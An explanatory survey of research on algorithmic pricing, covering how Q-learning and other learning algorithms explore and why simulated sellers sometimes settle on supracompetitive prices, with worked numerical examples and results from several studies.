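# Exploration and Other Properties of Learning Algorithms That Shape Price Competition

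## Price competition between learning algorithms

Algorithmic pricing is the use of software to set prices. Some pricing software follows fixed rules, while a learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts its prices in response to the profits they bring in and needs little or no prior information about the market. Online sellers adopted automated pricing early. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites an estimate that algorithms were involved in pricing about a third of the 1,600 best-selling products on Amazon in 2015. By 2018, prices on the site reportedly changed every ten minutes on average.

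US law has tried to keep prices fair for well over a century by banning secret agreements between sellers, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) recounts. Two algorithms that separately learn to charge a high price have made no such agreement. Some field evidence suggests that this happens. Assad and others, whose work Bichler and colleagues summarise, found that in German retail petrol markets with two stations, margins rose by 28% when both stations adopted pricing software, while the margins of local monopolies did not change. But firms rarely disclose details of their software, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues noted in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), so it is hard to tell from market data what an algorithm learned or how. Most research therefore runs algorithms against each other in simulated markets,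 where the researcher knows all the costs, sales and code.

### The repeated pricing game

Nearly all of these simulations use some version of Bertrand competition, a model from 1883 in which firms set their prices simultaneously. A demand function determines how much each firm sells at those prices, and a firm's profit is the quantity it sells times the difference between its price and its unit cost. In the repeated pricing game, the firms play this one-shot game repeatedly.

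Two prices serve as reference points. The competitive price is the Nash equilibrium price of the one-shot game, at which no seller gains by changing its own price alone. The monopoly price is what a single owner of all the sellers would charge to maximise their combined profit. A lasting price above the competitive one is supracompetitive, whatever its cause. If the game repeats and the sellers care enough about future profits, prices much higher than the competitive one can also form an equilibrium, because a seller may not cut its price for fear of how its rivals will respond.

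Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a market small enough to work through by hand. Two sellers have no costs and each charge either 0.5 or 2. Customers buy a total of 3 minus the lower price, all from the cheaper seller, or half from each if the prices match.

If both sellers charge 2, customers buy 3 − 2 = 1 unit, so each seller supplies half a unit and earns 1. If both charge 0.5, customers buy 2.5 units, so each seller supplies 1.25 units and earns 0.625. If only one charges 0.5, it supplies all 2.5 units and earns 1.25, and the other earns nothing.

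| Own price | Profit if the rival charges 2 | Profit if the rival charges 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 |

The bottom row beats the top row in both columns. Charging 0.5 is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning that it earns more whatever the rival does, and 0.5 is the competitive price. The monopoly price is 2, since the sellers' combined profit is 2 when both charge it and 1.25 otherwise. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each seller does better by undercutting, and both do worse when both undercut. (The short price list matters. Sellers free to pick any number would undercut each other all the way down to their cost of zero, and a monopolist would choose 1.5.)

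To compare outcomes across markets, researchers use the normalised profit gain, which Calvano and colleagues write as Δ:

Δ = (profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

The profit gain, Δ, is 0 when sellers earn what they would at the competitive price and 1 when they earn what they would at the monopoly price. In the two-price market, Δ = (profit − 0.625) / 0.375. If both sellers charge 2 half the time and both charge 0.5 the other half, each earns 0.8125 on average, a profit gain of 0.5.

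Δ can mislead readers in two ways. First, profits and prices don't always move together. Suppose the two sellers take turns undercutting each other. Each earns an average profit of 0.625, so Δ is 0, although the average posted price is 1.25, halfway between the competitive and the monopoly price. (Customers, who buy only from the cheaper seller, pay 0.5 throughout.) *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2024) reports a price index alongside the profit index for its simulated markets. Second, simulated sellers usually choose from a limited set of prices, which may not include the exact competitive price. In the main market of Calvano and colleagues, sellers who settle on the nearest available price above the competitive one already show a profit gain of about 12%, so a small positive Δ may be due more to rounding than to the algorithm.

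### Q-learning

The algorithm in most of these simulations is Q-learning, a general method for learning by trial and error which actions pay. In its simplest form it has no memory of past prices. The seller keeps one number for each price it can charge, the Q-value, which is its current estimate of the long-run profit from charging that price. After charging a price p and earning a profit π, it revises that price's estimate:

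Q(p) ← (1 − α) Q(p) + α [π + δ max Q]

Here max Q is the highest Q-value on the seller's list. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, sets how much next period's profit counts today. The term in square brackets is a new estimate of what the price is worth, equal to the profit just earned plus the discounted value of continuing with the price that looks best. The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. When α is small, old experience loses its influence slowly. The Q-values of prices the seller did not charge do not change.

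Take α = 0.1 and δ = 0.9, and suppose that both sellers have charged 2 for a long time. A profit of 1 in every period is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in the long run, so Q(2) is 10. Let Q(0.5) be 8, a leftover from earlier experience. The seller now tries 0.5 while its rival stays at 2. It earns 1.25, and the update is

Q(0.5) ← 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × (1.25 + 0.9 × 10) = 7.2 + 1.025 = 8.225

The cut was the seller's most profitable option in that period, but a price of 2 still has a much higher value on its list. Each further cut moves Q(0.5) a tenth of the remaining distance to 10.25, so it rises above 10 only after 21 more cuts, all made while the rival charges 2.

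A seller with memory keeps a separate list of Q-values for each situation, or state, it may find itself in. In the pricing literature the state is usually the set of prices that all sellers charged in the previous period. If s is the current state and s′ the one that follows, the update becomes

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α) Q(s, p) + α [π + δ max Q(s′, ·)]

where the last term is the highest Q-value on the list for the new state. The two-price market has four states, one for each combination of last period's prices, and so eight Q-values per seller.

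A seller without memory can only come to favour one price over the other, but a seller with memory can learn a rule such as "charge 2 if we both charged 2 last time, and 0.5 otherwise". It can also learn that a price cut may reduce its later profits. If both sellers would charge 0.5 for ever after a cut, the state that follows the cut is worth 0.625/(1 − 0.9) = 6.25. The fresh estimate for the cut is then 1.25 + 0.9 × 6.25 = 6.875, below the 10 from staying at 2.

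An algorithm with memory needs a larger table. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, which has two sellers and 15 prices, there are 225 states, and each seller must estimate 3,375 Q-values. With four sellers, each must estimate more than 750,000. Q-learning is slow because each seller updates only one Q-value per period, and each value needs many updates before it becomes a useful estimate.

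### Why a learner must explore

A seller that always charged the price with the highest Q-value could get stuck on the first price it tried. Suppose both memoryless sellers start with Q-values of zero and charge 2 in the first period. Each earns 1, so Q(2) rises to 0.1 while Q(0.5) stays at zero. Both sellers then keep charging 2, and neither ever observes that 0.5 would earn more. If both had started at 0.5, they would have stayed there for the same reason.

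*Learning to Charge More* (Chica, Guo and Lerman, 2025) proves a version of this trap for any number of Q-learning sellers who remember last period's prices and choose from any finite list of prices, not just two. The sellers experiment for a while, using a rule that gives every price some chance of being chosen, and then stop. With some positive probability, they all happen to charge the same high price throughout the experimental phase, never test an undercut, and stay at that price for good. The same argument applies to the competitive price, so the price they settle on depends on their early random draws. Because the proof counts only one particular run of luck, it gives a lower bound on the probability of getting stuck this way, not an estimate of how often real or simulated sellers would.

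Exploration means charging prices that do not currently look best, in order to learn what they earn. The commonest rule in this literature is ε-greedy choice. With probability 1 − ε the seller charges the price with the highest Q-value, and with probability ε it draws a price at random from the whole list. With two prices and ε = 0.1, the worse-looking price comes up one period in twenty, because half of the random draws land on the better-looking one anyway. The 21 price cuts from the earlier example would then take about 420 periods on average, assuming a rival that never moved from 2. (Another approach is to start all the Q-values too high, so that the seller works through the list as each price falls short.)

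Exploration costs money. A seller that tries a price of 2 against a rival charging 0.5 earns nothing in that period. A well-designed learner would weigh this cost against the value of the information, but Q-learning does not. The programmer sets in advance how and how much the algorithm explores.

### When the rival is learning too

Under suitable conditions, Q-learning is guaranteed to lead a single decision-maker to the best available choices if the environment follows fixed rules and the learner keeps trying every action in every state. For example, a seller in the two-price market would eventually learn to charge 0.5 if its rival followed a fixed rule without memory.

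The guarantee no longer holds when the rival is also learning, because what a price earns then depends on what the rival has learned so far, which makes the environment non-stationary. In the earlier example, this can reverse the seller's ranking of 0.5 and 2 within one period, even though demand and costs stay the same. After 21 successful cuts, the seller's Q(0.5) is about 10.004, just above Q(2), so the seller switches to 0.5. If the rival switches in the same period, the seller earns 0.625 instead of 1.25, and Q(0.5) drops to about 9.97, below Q(2).

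Banchio and Mantegazza call Q-learning "misspecified" for this kind of problem. The memoryless version estimates the value of each price as if it depended only on the seller's own choice, but it also depends on the rival's. Remembering last period's prices helps only partly, because those prices show what the rival did but not how its strategy is changing. A rival's experiments also add noise, so more exploration by one seller can make learning harder for the other. Calvano and colleagues point out that there is no general result on whether several Q-learners will converge, or whether they will be playing an equilibrium if they do, so they ran the simulation and checked both afterwards.

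### Two models of demand

Demand in the two-price market is all-or-nothing, so the cheapest seller serves every customer. This assumption fits markets where products are identical and customers see every price. If sellers have equal costs and can set any price, undercutting drives the competitive price down to cost.

Logit demand assumes that the products differ somewhat, so that a dearer seller still keeps some of its customers. Seller i's sales are

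qᵢ = exp((aᵢ − pᵢ)/μ) / [Σⱼ exp((aⱼ − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ)]

where the sum runs over all sellers. Here aᵢ measures the quality of seller i's product, and a₀ the appeal of buying from none of them. The parameter μ measures how different the products are; as it approaches zero they become perfect substitutes. Because customers are not entirely free to switch, the competitive price lies above cost. With the usual settings (two sellers, unit cost 1, quality 2, a₀ = 0 and μ = 0.25), Deng, Schiffer and Bichler (2025), in *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, put the competitive price at 1.473 and the monopoly price at 1.925, with profits of 0.223 and 0.337 per seller.

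The two models give a learner very different feedback. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price by 0.01. In the logit market, its profit rises from 0.337 to 0.342 and its rival is barely affected. In an all-or-nothing market with zero costs and demand of 1 minus the lower price, where the monopoly price is 0.5, the same cut doubles the seller's profit from 0.125 to 0.25 and leaves the rival with nothing. A seller priced above its rival in that market earns zero however large the gap, so it can't learn from its profit whether to raise or lower its price.

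How the demand model affects profits depends on the algorithm. When Deng and colleagues paired identical Q-learners, the profit gain was around 0.6 with logit demand and 0.5 with all-or-nothing demand. For deep Q-networks, which replace the table of Q-values with a neural network, it was about 0.1 with logit demand and 0.3 with all-or-nothing demand. Some older convergence proofs for logit markets rely on supermodularity, which roughly means that raising your price becomes more attractive when your rival raises theirs. Bichler and colleagues show that all-or-nothing demand lacks this property, so those proofs don't carry over to it. The logit market has become the usual test market. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) describes it as the standard benchmark, and *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses it to compare Q-learning with other algorithms, including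 language models.

The debate started when Calvano and colleagues let pairs of Q-learners with one period of memory compete in this logit market and found profit gains of 70% to 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration settings. When the researchers forced one seller to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned to the high price over several periods. But as Bichler and colleagues object, there is no evidence that Q-learning is especially common in real pricing software. Whether sellers using another algorithm would reach similar prices depends on which features of Q-learning produced the result and whether the other algorithm shares them.

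## What it takes for a result about one algorithm to hold for others

Policy writing often moves from a few algorithms to pricing software in general. An article from the American Antitrust Institute (2025), for example, points out that both Q-learning and language models learn to charge supracompetitive prices in experiments, and suggests on this basis that machine learning makes algorithms particularly susceptible to collusive pricing. Anyone who wants to extend a result to an untested algorithm needs four premises:

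1. Algorithm A produces an outcome in some market.
2. Property X of A produces that outcome.
3. Algorithm B also has X.
4. Nothing else in B, or in the market where B operates, cancels the effect of X.

Suppose that A is Q-learning, the outcome is a supracompetitive price and X is exploration that fades out. The argument then implies that any other algorithm that gradually stops exploring will also produce high prices, unless something prevents it.

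The researcher's set-up may account for part of the original result. In the main experiment of Calvano and colleagues, most of the 15 available prices lie above the competitive price of 1.473. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) calculated in *Artificial Collusion* that two sellers drawing from this list at random would charge 1.699 on average and show a profit gain of about 0.5 without having learned anything. With a list centred on the competitive price, random pricing gives a profit gain of about −0.5. But the list doesn't explain the whole result, because the reported gains of 70% to 90% came after random pricing had almost stopped, and they stayed above 60% when Calvano and colleagues extended the list downwards to just below cost.

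Whether a result holds for other algorithms also depends on what exactly the outcome was. Calvano and colleagues took the response to a forced price cut (the rival cuts too, then both prices recover) as a sign of learned punishment. In reply, den Boer and colleagues constructed a pair of strategies that produces this pattern without being an equilibrium. Each seller chooses between a high and a low price, and both charge the low price only after seller 1 has undercut seller 2. If the researcher forces seller 1 to cut once, both charge the low price in the next period and then return to the high price. Seller 1 loses money on the cut whenever δ is above about 0.27. But seller 1 never reacts when seller 2 undercuts, so seller 2 could undercut in every period without being punished.

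Even a solid result doesn't show which part of the algorithm caused it. To find out, a researcher has to change one part and keep the rest the same. In *Algorithmic collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2023) ran memoryless Q-learners in the same market with two ways of exploring. Prices fell almost to cost with random exploration but stayed well above cost with optimistic starting values. Q-learning alone therefore doesn't explain the high prices, which depended on how the algorithms explored.

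Whether another algorithm shares the property that produced a result can be a matter of judgement. One reason Calvano and colleagues (2020) gave for studying Q-learning was that it shares its architecture with programs that play Go and chess at a superhuman level. That similarity helps a result carry over only if the shared part is what raised prices. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, studies soft actor-critic, an algorithm that uses one neural network to estimate the value of prices and another to choose them. Changing a single weight in the first network shifts the estimates for all prices, whereas a Q-learning update changes only one estimate. Frick therefore places soft actor-critic closer to synchronous updating. But unlike synchronous algorithms, it never works out what the prices it didn't choose would have earned. If one-at-a-time updating is what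 matters in Q-learning, it isn't obvious whether soft actor-critic shares it.

The premise that nothing cancels the effect is the hardest to establish, since it covers everything else about B and the market. Deep Q-networks keep Q-learning's basic updating idea, but they priced much closer to the competitive level in Deng and colleagues' logit market. Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that random swings in demand reduced the average profit gain from 85% to 80%, or to 70% when the swings were larger. When an extra firm entered and left at random, the gain fell below 60%, and the sellers were playing an equilibrium in fewer than 10% of runs. The result was weaker but still present with each of these complications, but the researchers added them separately, and a real market may have all of them at once.

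### Three arguments that are easy to confuse with this one

An existence claim needs only the first premise. Calvano and colleagues described their experiment as a proof of concept. One good example is enough to refute the claim that algorithms cannot learn to collude without communicating, but it doesn't show how common such algorithms are. Den Boer and colleagues point out that existence can also be trivial, since a program that always charges the monopoly price earns monopoly profits against a copy of itself. An existence claim becomes interesting when a firm might plausibly choose the algorithm without knowing what its rival will use.

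Another argument is that cleverer algorithms will collude at least as well as simple ones. Deng and colleagues attribute this view to most existing studies of Q-learning. It treats general ability as property X, which makes sense if high prices depend on something that takes skill to learn, such as a punishment scheme. But if prices are high because the algorithms missed a profitable price cut, a better learner should find the cut and prices should fall. Chica and colleagues report that Abada and Lambin attribute Q-learners' high prices to imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. There is also evidence that cleverer algorithms collude well: Frick's more advanced algorithm reached collusive prices much sooner than Q-learning.

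A researcher can also test many algorithms without identifying the mechanism behind their prices. If they all price high, another may well do so too. This evidence is stronger when the algorithms differ more from one another and resemble the ones firms use. Calvano and colleagues tested 100 learning rates with each of 100 exploration speeds and ran 1,000 simulations for every combination. Those ten million runs are strong evidence that the result doesn't depend on one particular setting, but they all use the same algorithm, so they provide much less evidence about a bandit or a neural network.

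### What "determines the outcome" can mean

A statement such as "exploration determines whether prices are high" could mean that a certain kind of exploration is sufficient for high prices, that it is necessary, or that it leads to high prices only in combination with something else. Testing each of these claims requires a different experiment.

If a property X is sufficient for high prices, every algorithm with X should end up with them. To test this, researchers can keep X fixed, vary everything else, and look for a case where prices are competitive. If X is necessary, no algorithm without it should end up with high prices, so the test is to remove X and look for high prices anyway. If prices fall when X is removed from one algorithm, that shows only that this algorithm needed X to reach high prices in this market. Experiments can refute either claim but can't prove it, because both cover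 algorithms that nobody has simulated. A theorem about a whole class of algorithms can prove such a claim, within the theorem's assumptions.

To test whether two properties matter in combination, a researcher has to vary each independently of the other. The 2023 experiments of Calvano and colleagues come close to this for memory and patience. With random exploration, sellers without memory priced competitively, and so did sellers with memory who cared little about the future. Sellers with memory and a high δ earned more than 80% of monopoly profits. A researcher who tested memory only on impatient sellers would therefore have found no effect. Sellers with optimistic starting values reached high prices without memory, so the combination is not necessary for high prices.

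### What an algorithm's name covers

Q-learning is a bundle of design choices, and so are its alternatives. Take two that pricing researchers have also studied:

- An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) bandit, the type that Hansen, Misra and Pai set against each other, keeps the average profit each price has earned so far. It adds a bonus to each average, larger for prices it has tried less often, and charges the price with the highest total. "Bandit" refers to a row of slot machines with unknown payouts.
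- Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a neural network that assigns a probability to each price. After a batch of periods, it makes the prices that did better than expected more likely, while limiting how far the probabilities can move in one step.

| Design choice | Q-learning, as in the 2020 experiments | UCB bandit | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration rule | A random price with probability ε, which fades towards zero | No random draws; the bonus favours rarely tried prices | Draws from its learned probabilities, which usually narrow over time |
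| Updating rule | Revises one Q-value per period | Revises the average of the price just charged | Adjusts the whole network after each batch |
| Starting values | Average profit against a rival that prices at random | None; it tries every price once | Random network weights |
| Memory | Both sellers' last prices | No record of rivals' prices | Whatever past prices the programmer feeds in |
| Patience | δ = 0.95 | Looks only at immediate profit | A δ that the programmer sets |

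Switching from Q-learning to PPO changes every property in the table. If prices then fall, any of these changes could be responsible, or several together. Changing one property at a time would be more informative, although some overlap, because high enough starting values act as an exploration rule. For the same reason, two studies of "Q-learning" may not be about the same algorithm. The Q-learners with optimistic starting values in the 2023 experiments never chose a price at random, whereas the ones in the table do.

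### Is Q-learning a fair stand-in for commercial software?

Calvano and colleagues chose Q-learning partly because it is popular among computer scientists and partly because it has few parameters, each with a clear economic meaning. These are good reasons to start with Q-learning, but they don't show that it is typical of the algorithms firms use. Calzolari and Hanspach (2024), in *Pricing algorithms out of the box*, classified commercial repricing products from their suppliers' descriptions and found everything from fixed rules to self-learning AI. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) cites a later version of that paper, in which 27% of repricing companies say their algorithms are self-learning, a label that would fit the algorithms in any column of the table. Bichler and colleagues consider bandits a natural candidate, since an online seller usually sees only the profit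 from the price it charged.

Den Boer and colleagues argue that a sensible firm wouldn't want to use Q-learning, first because it learns too slowly. With the discount factor (δ) of 0.95 that Calvano and colleagues used, all profits after period 165 make up less than 0.1% of a seller's discounted total, but the algorithms take at least 400,000 periods to settle. In the first 165 periods they choose prices at random more than 164 times on average, so the profits that matter to the seller depend on which prices the algorithm can choose from, not on anything it has learned. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) makes a related distinction between judging an algorithm by its cumulative profit and judging it by the outcome it eventually reaches. Profit lost to exploration counts against the algorithm only under the first measure.

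To see why Q-learning is so slow, den Boer and colleagues reduced the price list to the competitive and the monopoly price. With one period of memory, each seller then has 16 possible strategies, few enough to check every pair for equilibrium. They ran 1,000 simulations in which ε fell gradually from 1. As long as a rival's prices are mostly random, there is no point in punishing it, and the only equilibrium is for both sellers always to charge the competitive price. An equilibrium in which both sellers punish a price cut and then return to the high price appears only when ε drops below 0.292, in period 12,308. To reach it, both sellers must happen to try the high price in the same period, perhaps several times. The chance that they do so in any given period is about 2% at this point and shrinks as ε falls.

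By about period 40,000, 41% of the runs had reached this equilibrium. In 2.4%, the sellers had settled on high prices that a single price cut would end permanently, and in 3.6% they had settled on permanent competition. The other 53% were not in equilibrium. When ε fell a hundred times faster, only 1% of runs reached either of the equilibria with punishment. The share of such equilibria also dropped to zero as the sellers became more patient, with δ approaching 1.

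The other main evidence is a contest with Exp3, a bandit algorithm that picks prices at random but gives higher probability to those with higher estimated profits so far. The table shows each seller's discounted profit gain at δ = 0.9999, a discount factor appropriate for a firm that changes prices daily and faces an annual interest rate of 3.7%.

| Own algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
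|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

Exp3 earns more whichever algorithm the rival uses. With the original price list the sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, since both would be better off if both used Q-learning. With a list centred on the competitive price, even that is no longer true: two Q-learners have a profit gain of −0.49 and two Exp3 sellers −0.05. (At δ = 0.95 the algorithms do about equally well, because neither has time to learn.)

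Q-learners' high profits also depend on facing the opponent they trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained sellers with new opponents, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, although the sellers regained most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time. In the simulations, both sellers start at the same moment with the same settings and price list, and with starting values that they could calculate only if they already knew the profit function. The later journal version of *Artificial Collusion* concludes that this much synchronisation suggests the need for an explicit cartel agreement. It also says that whether autonomous collusion is a potential threat "remains to be seen".

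In 2022, den Boer and colleagues set five conditions for a convincing demonstration. Demand should be random, and the sellers shouldn't know the demand function. Researchers should measure profit by the firm's own objective and shouldn't synchronise the starting times. The algorithm should do well against both itself and reasonable competitive alternatives.

Frick gives the best reply to the objection that collusion takes too long to matter. A δ of 0.99 per half-hour would make a profit one year away worth about 10⁻⁷⁷ of its face value. No real firm discounts that heavily, and the 165-period horizon has the same weakness. Frick's sellers instead maximise average profit, with no discounting. They can reach collusive prices within 50,000 periods, and in 36% of simulations learned punishments make a one-period price cut unprofitable. At one price change an hour, 50,000 periods is just under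 six years, compared with 114 years for the million or so that Q-learning needs. This answers the objection to the existence claim. But demand in Frick's main market is not random and both sellers use the same algorithm, so the result doesn't meet all five conditions. It also doesn't show which property made the difference, because Frick's algorithm differs from Q-learning in its price list, updating, exploration and objective.

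Conjeaud (2023), in *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration*, partly answers the point about sensible firms. He finds that when two firms each choose how much their Q-learner explores, both earn more than the competitive profit in every equilibrium. However, the firms can't choose Exp3.

Another response is to study simpler software instead of Q-learning. Baek, Farias and Wu (2026), in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices*, agree that it is unclear whether the Q-learning results apply to the systems firms most often use. They study sellers who repeatedly fit a straight-line demand curve to their own past prices and sales, leaving out rivals' prices, and then charge the price that looks most profitable. If the sellers' prices tend to rise together, each seller loses few customers when it raises its own price, concludes that customers don't mind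 paying more, and sets its price too high.

Prices end up above the competitive level if the sellers begin by experimenting with similar prices that are all above that level or all below it. With two sellers, at least a quarter of the possible pairs of average starting prices meet this condition. If the condition holds in practice, common pricing software can raise prices even if Q-learning is unrepresentative, but the cause is a gap in the demand model rather than any property that the Q-learning experiments identified. The effect also appeared, and did so quickly, in simulations with varied products and customers that Baek and colleagues calibrated to the Boston rental market.

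## Random exploration and exploration driven by optimistic starting values

A seller whose starting Q-values are too high explores without drawing prices at random, because each price it tries turns out to be worth less than its starting Q-value, which leads the seller to try another. Two teams have run Q-learners that explore this way, and both found high prices in markets where the sellers could not punish each other. The teams disagree about how much random exploration would have helped.

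### How optimistic starting values work

*The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) simulates a market with two sellers and a unit cost of 2. Customers buy one unit in total at any price up to 10 and nothing above that, so the monopoly price is 10. The sellers choose from 100 prices, two of which, 2.03 and 2.13, are competitive equilibria. They have no memory and care only about current profit (δ = 0). With α = 0.1, a seller's new estimate of the profit from a price is 0.9 times the old estimate plus 0.1 times the profit just earned.

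Each starting Q-value is a random draw between 10 and 20. No price can earn more than 8, so all of these values are too high. After the initial draw, nothing is random, and the seller always charges the price with the highest Q-value.

Suppose a price of 6 has the highest value, 19.8, and a price of 3 has the next highest, 19.7. The seller charges 6. If the rival is cheaper, the seller earns nothing and Q(6) drops to 17.82. A price of 3 now has the highest value, so the seller charges that. Even if it wins every customer, it earns only 1, and Q(3) drops to 17.83. The seller then tries the next price, and goes through the list many times. A starting value of 15 takes 13 trials without a sale to fall below 4, the most either seller can earn when their prices match.

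Once the estimates reach realistic levels, high prices have an advantage. A price of 3 can never earn more than 1, so its estimate keeps falling whatever the rival does, while a price of 9 earns 7 against a rival that charges more and 3.5 in a tie. The process ends when both sellers charge the same price and each earns at least as much from half the market as it estimates it would earn at any other price.

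In one run described by Asker and colleagues, no price earned more than its estimate until period 1,119, and the sellers settled on 8.89 in period 1,645. Each then earned about 3.4 per period. The next price down, 8.79, would have earned 6.79, but both sellers had a lower estimate for it than for 8.89 and never charged it again. They had tried it earlier, when the rival was charging a different price, so their information was out of date. A seller whose estimates start at zero and who sticks to its first price, by contrast, has no information about the alternatives. Calvano and colleagues cite Sutton and Barto, who warn in their reinforcement learning textbook against using optimistic starting values in changing environments.

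All 100 runs ended well above the competitive price, with a median price of 8.34. The effect depends on the number of sellers and on demand. With three sellers the median was 2.84, and with four only 20% of runs ended above the competitive level. But with logit demand, 61% of runs ended above that level even with six sellers.

An ε-greedy seller could have left 8.89, because it retests prices regardless of their estimates. It would eventually try 8.79 at random and earn 6.79. If its estimate for 8.79 were 3, two such trials would be enough to raise that estimate above the one for 8.89.

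### Boltzmann exploration

Boltzmann exploration, also known as softmax or logit choice, is random too, but it favours prices with higher estimates. The seller charges price p with probability

Pr(p) = exp(Q(p)/T) / Σ exp(Q(p′)/T)

where the sum runs over all prices p′ on the list. The parameter T is the temperature. At a very high T all prices are about equally likely, and as T approaches zero the seller almost always picks the best-looking one. With two prices whose Q-values are 10 and 8, the worse-looking price has a 45% chance at T = 10, a 12% chance at T = 1 and a chance of about two in a billion at T = 0.1. Under ε-greedy choice its chance would be ε/2 however large the gap. A Boltzmann seller therefore wastes fewer periods on prices that look bad, but it also rarely finds out that one of them has become good.

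Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak used this rule in a 2008 study, which is also a chapter of Waltman's *Computational and Game-Theoretic Approaches for Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Their sellers choose quantities, the market price is 40 minus total output, and each unit costs 4 to produce. All Q-values start at zero, so the starting values are not optimistic. T starts at 1,000 and shrinks by 0.001% per period for a million periods. Two memoryless sellers with α = 0.5 ended with an average joint profit of 314.7, compared with 288 in the one-shot equilibrium and 324 for a monopolist. Their profit gain was therefore 0.74, compared with 0.31 when α = 0.05.

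To explain this, Waltman and Kaymak analysed a version with two sellers and two possible output levels. Suppose each seller can produce 10 or 12 units. If both produce 12, the competitive output, each earns 144. If both produce 10, each earns 160. A seller that produces 10 while its rival produces 12 earns 140.

- When both sellers are producing 10, the Q-values are usually about 160 for 10 and 144 for 12, a gap of 16. At T = 2, the chance that either seller experiments in a given period is about 0.07%.
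- When both are producing 12, the gap is usually no more than 4. The chance that both experiment in the same period is then at least 1.4%.

The sellers can leave the collusive output only if at least one of them experiments. A single period in which both experiment is usually enough for them to leave the competitive output, provided that α is above 0.2 in this example. Because a joint experiment is more likely than a lone one, the sellers spend most of their time colluding, and that share approaches 100% as T approaches zero. With a fixed ε, a lone experiment is always more likely than a joint one, and Waltman and Kaymak's simulated sellers then spent most of their time at the competitive output.

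The argument depends on the payoffs. In the market with prices of 0.5 and 2, the gap is 0.375 at the high price and can reach 0.625 at the low one, so the inequality fails. *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma* (Dolgopolov, 2024) derives a general condition on the learning rate and the payoffs that determines whether memoryless learners end up cooperating. According to Chica and colleagues' summary of the result for Boltzmann exploration, cooperation is possible only if learning is fast enough.

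Calvano and colleagues suggest instead that Waltman and Kaymak lowered the temperature too quickly for the sellers to learn properly. That may have contributed to the simulation results, but it can't explain the theorem, which holds the temperature fixed and lets the game run forever.

### Changing the mode of exploration

In their 2023 experiments, Calvano and colleagues used a market like that of Asker and colleagues, except that the unit cost is 1 and the monopoly price is 2. They used 15 equally spaced prices, with the lowest two below cost and the highest above 2, and averaged 1,000 runs for each setting.

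The randomly exploring sellers have a learning rate of 0.3 and the same fading ε and starting values as in the 2020 experiments. Those starting values give them no extra reason to explore. The optimistic sellers start with random values that are all above the true ones.

Without memory, sellers that explored randomly almost always ended at about 1.07, the lowest available price above cost, and never more than one step higher. Sellers with optimistic starting values ended well above cost. When the two methods were combined, more random exploration brought prices closer to cost, and so did lower starting values at the same rate of random exploration.

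With one period of memory, the results depended on the discount factor:

| Exploration | δ near 0 | High δ |
|---|---|---|
| Random (ε-greedy) | Competitive prices | High prices, with more than 80% of monopoly profits |
| Optimistic starting values | High prices | High prices |

Under random exploration, prices rose with the discount factor δ. Asker and colleagues also found that sellers with optimistic starting values reached high prices even at δ = 0, where they put no weight on future profits. These sellers' average final price was 8.73 with memory and 8.33 without.

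### Genuine and spurious collusion

Calvano and colleagues call collusion genuine if a scheme of rewards and punishments sustains the high prices, and spurious if prices stay high only because the algorithms miss a chance to earn more. Sellers without memory can't punish a price cut because they have no record of past prices. Sellers with δ near zero can punish one, but they put almost no weight on future profits, so the threat of punishment doesn't deter them. In both cases, any collusion must be spurious.

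For patient sellers with memory, the price alone doesn't show whether they would punish a price cut. When the researchers forced a price cut, sellers that had explored randomly punished it. Optimistic sellers with no memory or a δ near zero did not. The researchers do not report the test for patient optimistic sellers with memory.

Optimistic starting values can produce genuine as well as spurious collusion. *Self-Play Q-learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that Q-learners with one period of memory move from always defecting to a strategy called Pavlov if their starting values are high enough and their learning rate is small enough. In a pricing game, Pavlov means charging the high price if both sellers chose the same price last period and the low price otherwise. If one seller cuts its price, both therefore charge the low price for one period and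 then return to the high one. The result also holds with some ε-greedy exploration, but it assumes that both players share one table of Q-values, which rival firms would not do.

Spurious collusion does not require optimistic starting values either. The trap that Chica and colleagues describe, in which sellers never try undercutting, can arise under Boltzmann exploration even when all Q-values start at zero. With two sellers and 15 prices, their lower bound on the probability of this trap is at most about 0.002%.

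### Adding random trials to optimistic sellers

Asker and colleagues tested whether random trials would fix the problem in their own market. They kept the optimistic starting values and had each seller pick a random price with probability ε = k^(−1/θ) in period k, where a higher θ means more frequent trials. After 10,000 periods, about twice as long as the sellers needed to settle without random trials, they switched the trials off and let prices settle. They ran 100 simulations for each θ. The table shows five of their ten θ settings, with the expected number of random trials per price calculated from the formula.

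| θ | Chance of a random price in period 10,000 | Random trials per price | Fewest times any price was charged | Median final price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1 | 14 | 8.03 |
| 2 | 1% | 2 | 17 | 7.68 |
| 4 | 10% | 13 | 24 | 6.27 |
| 6 | 22% | 26 | 33 | 5.01 |
| 10 | 40% | 44 | 48 | 4.15 |

The median fell by almost half but stayed well above 2.13, the highest competitive price. At every θ, at least one run ended at the monopoly price of 10.

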